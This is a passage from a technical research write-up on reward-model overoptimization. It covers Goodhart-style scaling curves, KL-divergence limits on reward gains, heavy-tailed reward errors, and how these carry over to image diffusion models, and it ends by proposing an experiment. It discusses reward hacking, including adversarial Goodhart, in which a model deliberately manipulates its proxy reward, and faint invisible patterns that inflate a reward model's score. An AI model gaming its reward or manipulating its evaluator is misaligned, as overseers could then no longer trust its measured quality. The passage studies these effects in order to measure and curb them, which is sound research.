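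The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimization. Some changes to a language model increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-chosen change can greatly alter the model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

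*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculates the highest reward any method could achieve at each KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n with up to 10,000 samples came close to this limit. PPO, GRPO and DPO (which trains directly on human comparisons) all fell well short.

In the original experiments, adding a KL penalty to the reward increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged, so it had the same effect on quality as stopping early. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that this result may depend on the training settings. leogao guessed that runs with a higher penalty need many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and that something odd happens during the extra steps.

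### Later tests of the curves

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, yet they overoptimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods, with seven strengths of KL penalty, to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person, which took the place of the gold reward. Performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and many runs with a weak penalty peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

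The reinforcement learning equation fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n equation, fitted them about as well. The results support the rise and fall but don't show which equation is right. Neither equation can hold at large distances here, because both eventually fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

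The same pattern appears when a language model grades answers against a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models this way, with GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. On difficult medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak. Grading on a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline.

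These newer experiments did not refit the two equations. Yang and colleagues plotted their results against training steps, and Aouad and colleagues studied the height of the peak rather than the shape of the curve. Raychev and colleagues fitted curves against KL divergence but chose not to rely on them because earlier processing had smoothed some of the recorded values. The rise and fall is well established for current language models, but the evidence for the exact equations still comes mainly from the GPT-3 experiments.

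### Goodhart's law and the two coefficients

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpreted a and b using an existing classification of the ways this can happen.

Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high proxy reward then partly selects for lucky noise. With both rewards measured from their averages, the expected gold reward of an output is

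gold = proxy × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. This is called regressional Goodhart. It makes the proxy too optimistic, but the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues see it in the difference between a and the steeper slope of the proxy reward.

The fall must have another cause, and they attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outputs beyond the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In the forum discussion, a commenter doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly. leogao replied that one part of the noise effect can be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

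Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a more exact account. An ideal optimizer with a KL penalty of strength λ reweights the reference model's outputs, multiplying the probability of an output with proxy reward r by

w = e^(r/λ) / (average of e^(r/λ))

The gain in gold reward then exactly equals the covariance between the gold reward and the weight w over the reference model's outputs. A weaker penalty puts more of the weight on the outputs with the highest proxy rewards, so the gain depends more on the gold rewards of those few outputs.

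A simple case connects this formula to the curves. Let the proxy reward follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let outputs with proxy reward r have an average gold reward of

u·r − v·(r² − 1)

Reweighting shifts the bell curve upwards by 1/λ without changing its width. The KL divergence is 1/(2λ²), so the shift equals √2·d, and the gold reward becomes

R = √2·u·d − 2v·d²

This is the best-of-n equation, with a = √2·u and b = 2v. If v is zero, only the noise effect remains and the gold reward rises in a straight line. The invented coefficients used earlier, a = 1 and b = 0.2, correspond to u = 0.71 and v = 0.1. With those values, an output two standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward of 1.11, compared with 1.41 if the relationship were straight. A bend this small would be easy to miss in a test on ordinary outputs, yet it makes the gold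 reward start to fall once the average proxy reward passes 3.5. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that the proxy's accuracy among the best outputs is what matters, not its accuracy overall.

The formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues describes an ideal optimizer, and they did not test it on overoptimization. PPO falls well short of that ideal, so the formula does not explain why reinforcement learning should follow a logarithmic curve.

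### Where the curves could break down

An imperfect proxy need not make the gold reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-n never does any harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the curve: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline.

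They also state a theorem that, for any bounded gold reward, the gold reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. This holds if the gold reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases, but it can fail otherwise. For example, suppose outputs are good if their proxy reward lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.999th, and bad everywhere else. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output is then 40% for n = 1, 61% for n = 3, 9% for n = 100, 90% for n = 10,000 and almost zero for n = 1,000,000, so a curve fitted only up to n = 100 would not predict the later rise and fall.

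A KL penalty can also fail when the proxy makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the reference model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which would make this failure less likely.

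Gao and colleagues also advise caution in extrapolating their curves. They did not expect to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which the model being trained deliberately manipulates the proxy, because their models were not capable enough to do this. They write that the curves may no longer hold if models become able to.

A reward model with adversarial directions could cause the same problem without deliberate manipulation. The curves are predictable only if the proxy's errors grow gradually as the generator moves away from the reference model. An adversarial pattern that the reference model almost never produces has no effect on the early part of the curve, so a fit to that part can't be used to predict the pattern's later effect. The original curves also come from best-of-n and PPO, which are less likely than reward backpropagation to reach such a pattern.

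The curve for images could then have a different shape, because a faint pattern would raise the proxy reward steeply while the gold reward stayed flat until the pattern became visible. Neither equation allows for such a plateau. The distance on the horizontal axis is also harder to measure for diffusion models.

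## Whether the curves carry over to diffusion models

For best-of-n sampling, at least, the distance is as easy to calculate for images as for text. Give each output a rank u, the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. The rank of a random output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether the output is a poem or a picture. Keeping the best of n makes an output of rank u more common by a factor of n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning outputs:

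log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The second step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the winners. Neither pixels nor tokens appear anywhere in the calculation.

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n assumes that there are no ties. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound in general. For example, suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better one every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The paper also proves that the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output, so the error matters mainly when a model often repeats itself.

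A diffusion model almost never generates exactly the same image twice, whereas a language model may well repeat a short answer. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs and gives conditions under which it is exact, so the formula is, if anything, safer to use for images than for text. The reward can still create ties. If an object detector gives the maximum score to half of all images, best-of-n on that reward can't move the generator more than 0.69 nats from its original distribution.

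### How much reward a nat can buy

The exchange rate between distance and reward should carry over too. Take the linear reward from the argument about adversarial examples, and suppose that the reference model's images scatter around an average picture, with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation s in each pixel value. The reward then follows a bell curve with standard deviation

σ = s × ‖g‖

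where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the reward's gradient. Adding the same pattern δ to every image costs

K = ‖δ‖² / (2s²)

nats. It raises the reward by at most ‖g‖ × ‖δ‖, which happens when the pattern points along the gradient. Since ‖δ‖ = s√(2K), the largest possible gain is

‖g‖ × s√(2K) = σ√(2K)

The number of pixels has dropped out.

An optimizer can do other things besides adding a fixed pattern, but none of them would do better. Aouad and colleagues give a short proof. For any trained distribution that is K nats from the reference model, and any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the average gain to

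K/t + (1/t) × log(average of e^(t(r − μ)))

where r is the reward, μ is its mean under the reference model, and the average covers the reference model's outputs. For a bell curve the second term equals tσ²/2. The sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). As Mroueh points out, this limit depends only on how the reward is distributed under the reference model, so a better training method cannot beat it.

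Now take the 150,528 values that a typical CLIP-based reward model reads, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let s be 0.1. An invisible pattern moves each value by 1/255, in whichever direction raises the reward. It costs

150,528 × (1/255)² / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 116 nats

At 116 nats, the reward can rise by at most 15.2 standard deviations. This pattern gains about 12 if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve. It falls short of the limit because it moves every value equally instead of moving the influential ones more. The figure of 310 in the original argument compared an aimed change with a random change of the same size. Here the comparison is with the reference model's own noise, which is 25.5 times as large, so the gain is 310 divided by 25.5, or about 12.

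The score can rise just as much per nat with text. In the earlier example of a 500-token text, each position has two equally good words, whose effects on the score follow a bell curve and add up. A language model could favour the higher-scoring word at each position, more strongly where the choice affects the score more. With 116 nats, it would raise the score by about 13.5 standard deviations.

In this simple model, continuity gives no advantage per nat. Any advantage must come from how many nats an optimizer can use before anyone notices. The image's 116 nats all went into a change that people can't see, so the gold reward didn't change. Doubling the shift to 2/255 would use 463 nats, gain 24 standard deviations and still be very hard to see. The text can reach at most 347 nats and 18 standard deviations, by using the higher-scoring word every time, and real sentences offer far fewer than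 500 free choices. Best-of-n can hardly use the extra nats available in images, because reaching even 116 would take more than 10⁵⁰ samples.

Independent noise of 0.1 in every pixel value is unrealistic, because neighbouring pixels in real pictures vary together and fine detail varies much less. If s were 0.01, the same pattern would raise the reward by the same number of points but add about 11,600 nats of KL divergence. An accurate KL penalty should therefore be very good at suppressing faint patterns the reference model doesn't already produce.

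### Rewards with extreme errors

The limit of σ√(2K) fails if very high rewards are much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues explain why such heavy tails make a KL penalty useless. Suppose the chance that a random output scores above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A trained generator that produces them once in 1,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average reward by about 1.5 points with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. With a bell curve of the same width, that divergence would allow a gain of at most 0.14 points. If the generator instead produced scores above a million once in a million outputs, it would gain the same 1.5 points with an even smaller divergence.

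The text reward models they tested did not behave this way. They searched for token strings that one of these models, Starling 7B, would score highly. Writing the best of these strings 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. They did not test image reward models.

Continuous outputs alone do not produce heavy tails. A diffusion model turns bell-curve noise into an image, so its reward is a function of that noise. Suppose the reward never changes by more than L when the noise moves by one unit of length. By a standard theorem, the reward's tails are then no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation L, and the gain for K nats is at most L√(2K). But L can be very large if the reward is sharp. The optimizer may then gain much more from K nats than the ordinary spread of scores suggests, because a sample of typical images would miss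 the few rare ones where the reward changes steeply.

### Measuring the distance along the denoising path

Unlike a language model, a diffusion model gives no total probability for a finished output, because countless paths of half-finished images lead to the same picture. Developers therefore usually measure the KL divergence between whole paths. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, write it as a sum over the steps. In simplified notation, each step contributes the average of

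‖m_new − m_ref‖² / (2σ²)

where m_new and m_ref are the cleaner images that the trained generator and the reference model predict from the same noisy one, and σ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise added at that step.

This path divergence is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images. *PRDP* (2024), which introduces a method for training diffusion models on differences in reward, includes a short proof based on this identity:

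path KL = final-image KL + average KL between the paths that lead to the same image

The last term cannot be negative. It is zero for best-of-n, because selection depends only on the finished image and so doesn't change the relative probabilities of the paths to that image. Training may well change them, in which case path KL would overstate the trained generator's distance but not that of best-of-n. A graph of both methods against path KL would then make training look less efficient than it is.

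The exaggeration can be enormous. Imagine an image that consists of a single number. The reference model starts from noise with standard deviation 1 and adds a little fresh noise at the end, and training shifts the result by 0.1. The finished images have hardly changed, with a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats. The path KL depends on the fresh noise:

| Standard deviation of the fresh noise | Final-image KL (nats) | Path KL (nats) |
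|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| 0 | 0.005 | infinite |

The case in the last row is common in practice. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues note in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* that developers often add fresh noise during training, so that the generator tries different images, and switch it off when people use the generator. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with a policy gradient method. In their best run, the score rose from 0.320 to 1.031 with fresh noise and to 0.915 without it. Switching off the noise preserved 84% of the gain but would make the path KL infinite. Researchers therefore have to fix the amount of noise before they plot a curve against path KL, and they can't directly compare curves from two samplers.

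Training can also increase the distance without affecting the reward, through the kind of style drift that McAllister and colleagues saw. This drift stretches the horizontal axis, especially for training methods with noisier updates. The same can happen in language models, but there the divergence at least measures a change in the finished text.

Path KL is still useful as a penalty, because an upper bound is enough to keep a generator close to the reference model. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) adds this penalty to reward backpropagation and computes its gradient through only the last few steps. An upper bound is much less suitable for locating the peak of a curve.

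### Other measures of distance

Some methods leave the weights alone and search for better starting noise. For these methods, how far the noise has moved is not a reliable measure of how much the distribution of images has changed. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proves in Proposition 1 that two starting noises can be close together while the distributions of images they lead to are not. Denoising is far from linear, so a tiny change in the starting noise can produce a markedly different picture for the same prompt.

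Zhai and colleagues penalize changes in the images, whereas Tang and colleagues penalize unlikely noise. To compute the penalty, Zhai and colleagues sum the squared size of the model's predicted correction over the denoising steps, for both the original and the optimized noise, and take the difference between the two totals. In a test that rewarded dark images, Tang and colleagues' method produced almost completely black pictures that left out the white cat in the prompt, while Zhai and colleagues' method kept the main content. People preferred the newer method's images to those of the older one in 80.3% of comparisons.

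Zhai and colleagues derive their penalty as a stand-in for an upper bound on the KL divergence between the optimized images and those from the starting noise. It would make a poor horizontal axis for the curves because swapping the two noises reverses its sign, so it can be negative, while a KL divergence can't. It also uses images from only one particular starting noise for comparison, whereas the curves for language models compare the trained model with the reference model's full distribution of outputs.

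Passaro, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the usual penalty acts on how the generator moves from noise to image, while developers care about which images come out. So they add a term to each image's reward that depends on how the current batch differs from the reference model's images. One version, which needs no extra neural network, takes the average distance in latent space between a new image and a reference image, then subtracts half the average distance within each of the two groups. The result is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

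Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to place the right objects in a scene and, separately, to write legible text. At the same reward, adding the new terms reduced drift from the reference model by up to 12% and increased image variety by up to 29%, compared with using only the usual penalty. On the object task, the version without an extra network took 7% more training time and gave 9% more variety. They kept the usual penalty as well because it made training more stable. Researchers can estimate a distance of this kind from samples, and it doesn't depend on the path or on the sampler's noise. But the distance is not measured in nats, so the σ√(2K) limit doesn't apply, and nobody knows what shape the overoptimization curve would have against it.

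### The nearest published data

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have fitted either of Gao and colleagues' two equations to a diffusion model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that there was little statistical evidence on how well KL penalties and early stopping worked for image generators. They measured overoptimization by checking whether training on one reward also raised others. Most later work has done the same, usually at a few checkpoints and without measuring the trained model's distance from the initial one.

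The closest thing to a curve comes from *PRDP*, which includes a comparison of three KL penalties. All the runs trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 250 epochs on the LAION aesthetics score, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. One further run used the policy gradient method of Black and colleagues without a penalty. HPSv2 and PickScore, which played no part in the training, stand in for the gold reward:

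| Training | Aesthetics score (the proxy) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| PRDP, KL weight 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |
| PRDP, KL weight 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, KL weight 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| Policy gradient, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |

Both substitutes rise and then fall as the penalty gets weaker, as expected from the curves for language models. They differ at a KL weight of 1, where HPSv2 is already below its starting value and PickScore is still above its own. HPSv2 also rises by only 0.0005 before it falls.

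We can use these numbers to test the equations roughly if we assume that the distance grows in proportion to the gain in aesthetics score. If we fit the best-of-n equation to PickScore at KL weights of 10 and 1, it predicts 0.2156 at a weight of 0.1, almost exactly the starting value. The reinforcement learning equation predicts 0.2174. The measured value was 0.2038, so PickScore fell much faster than either equation predicts. HPSv2 shows the same pattern, with predictions of about 0.272 and 0.274 and a measured value of 0.265.

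The larger fall might mean that images deteriorate faster than text, but a simpler explanation is that the generator moved much further than the assumption allows. Its score of 9.70 is close to 10, the highest rating in the aesthetics predictor's training data, and it may have had to move a long way to gain the last point or so. Two fitted points can't settle which explanation is right. The damage also has a clear cause that doesn't involve invisible patterns. The aesthetics predictor doesn't read the prompt, and the generators with little or no penalty ignored the prompt and drew similar pictures for every animal.

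*GRPO-Guard* (2026) tracks quality during training with a gold score that combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. It reports that true quality typically improves along with the proxy only briefly and can then get worse. It attributes this to a fault in how Flow-GRPO limits its updates. The method is supposed to stop making a denoising step more likely once its probability has risen too far in one round of training, but a bias in the calculation kept this limit from ever taking effect. Human raters, who compared 100 pairs of images for each of two tasks, judged the corrected method's images to be better.

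In these experiments, reward hacking was severe when the generator trained on a check for objects or legible text, and relatively minor when it trained on PickScore. This fits better with gaps in what a reward covers than with adversarial patterns, which might be expected to work better against a learned reward that takes every pixel as input. But the PickScore runs also used different settings, and PickScore measures something much closer to the combined gold score than a text-reading program does.

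The KL penalty also behaves differently from what Gao and colleagues found for text, where it worked much like stopping early. In the text-rendering task, adding a penalty to Flow-GRPO slowed training substantially, and the corrected method reached a higher gold score than Flow-GRPO even when both used the same penalty. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) penalizes only images that rank far higher within their batch under the proxy than under two other reward models. Penalizing about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking in its experiments. If so, the gold reward depends on which images the generator changes as well as on how far it moves, and a single curve against KL divergence can't describe every training method.

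Some evidence suggests that larger reward models help with images as they do with text. *RewardDance* (2025) scaled image reward models from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and found that larger ones led to less reward hacking and better images. The direction matches the text results, where larger reward models had a smaller b, but it is unknown whether b falls by the same amount for each tenfold increase in size. He et al. object that a larger reward model is still unreliable on images unlike its training data, and Ban et al.'s reward model, with 27 billion parameters, did not prevent overoptimization.

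### The curves that each view predicts

The matched pair of image generators proposed earlier, one with continuous outputs and one that picks codes from a fixed set, should produce different curves under each of the three explanations:

| | Best-of-n | Policy gradient | Reward backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuity is the cause** | Nearly the same curve for both generators | The continuous generator does worse | The continuous generator does much worse |
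| **Gradient access is the cause** | The same curve for both | The same curve for both | Both generators peak sooner and lower than with scores alone |
| **Weak reward models are the cause** | The same curve for both | The same curve for both | About the same as with scores alone |

Best-of-n can't distinguish between the views, because it moves the output distribution too few nats from the base generator to use the extra room that continuous outputs offer. It is still worth running to test whether the two generators start out equal. If they already differ at n = 100, the reward model probably judges one generator's images less accurately than the other's.

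If continuity is the cause, the shape of the curve should change as well. While the generator is adding an invisible pattern, the proxy reward rises and the gold reward stays level. In the example with 150,528 pixel values, this level stretch would last for 116 nats, up to a distance of 10.8, and the proxy would gain 12 standard deviations. The gold reward would start to fall only once the pattern became visible. Neither of the two equations has such a level stretch.

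If weak reward models are the cause, the curves should depend mainly on the reward model. Using a larger one, or one trained on more comparisons, should reduce b by about the same amount for both generators and all three optimizers. If continuity is the cause, a larger reward model might not help much, because it could be just as sensitive to small changes. Training the reward model to be less sensitive to them should help the continuous generator more than the other generator.

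### An experiment to tell them apart

Researchers could test these predictions by repeating the experiment of Gao and colleagues with images. The main difficulty is choosing the gold model, which provides the training labels and defines quality in the experiment. An ordinary neural network would be a poor choice because invisible patterns might fool it too, and the experiment would then count them as real improvements. One solution is to average the gold model's scores over several altered copies of each image, such as flipped, recompressed and slightly noisy versions. The optimizer has no access to the gold model, so it can't adapt to these alterations. Human raters should also compare images from several checkpoints in each run to confirm that the gold score still agrees with their judgments late in training.

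The data could be collected the way Aouad and colleagues did it. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference model and had the gold model compare 300 separate pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. In the image version, half of the pairs would come from each generator. The gold model could have about 30 billion parameters, and the proxies 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 billion. Before training starts, each proxy would have to be about equally accurate on new pairs from the two generators.

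For best-of-n, a pool of 10,000 images per prompt would reach 8.2 nats. The same pool could be used to estimate what an ideal optimizer could achieve, because the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues needs only samples from the reference model and their scores. That estimate becomes unreliable once a few images have most of the weight, so it would cover only the early part of the curve. The policy gradient and backpropagation runs would have no KL penalty and would continue well past the peak. Two generators, two training methods, four proxies and three repetitions make 48 training runs. The generator that picks codes would need a smooth approximation such as Gumbel-softmax for backpropagation, and the error in that approximation could make the gradient look less harmful than it is.

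For the generator that picks codes, the distance is exact when measured between code sequences. For the diffusion model, researchers could put upper and lower bounds on the KL. Path KL, with the sampler's noise fixed, gives the upper bound. The proxy scores give the lower bound. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve, a KL of K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K), so a rise of m standard deviations requires at least m²/2 nats. Bounds of 40 and 60 nats would place the distance, which is the square root of the KL, between 6.3 and 7.7, and that is precise enough to compare curves. Bounds of 40 and 4,000 nats would be useless, and researchers would have to plot the gold reward against the proxy reward instead. In the text experiments, that kind of plot also made the optimizers look more alike.

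A third generator could avoid the problem by producing an image patch by patch, drawing the numbers for each patch from a normal distribution that depends on the patches before it. Its outputs would be continuous, but no step would overwrite an earlier one, so the KL divergence would be a simple sum, as it is for text. If this generator's curves matched the diffusion model's, researchers could trust the diffusion model's distances more.

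The analysis should fit the equations to the checkpoints before the peak and test them on the rest. It should also try a different equation, as Rafailov and colleagues did with a quadratic in the KL divergence, because more than one equation can produce a rise and fall. Comparing b between generators makes sense only if the same equation fits both.

Researchers should also check whether a fall in gold reward comes from worse images or from less variety. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) defines a measure suited to this, which takes the expected reward of the trained generator's best image out of N and subtracts the same quantity for the reference model. Suppose the reward is the gold score. If training improved the average image but removed the rare, exceptionally good ones, the difference would be positive at N = 1 and negative at large N.

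A level stretch in the gold reward would not by itself confirm the continuity view, because the gold reward could also stay level if the proxy gives too much reward for a visible feature that doesn't affect the gold reward, such as a particular background colour. Scoring flipped or recompressed copies with the proxy, the test suggested earlier for adversarial patterns, could help to distinguish the two explanations.
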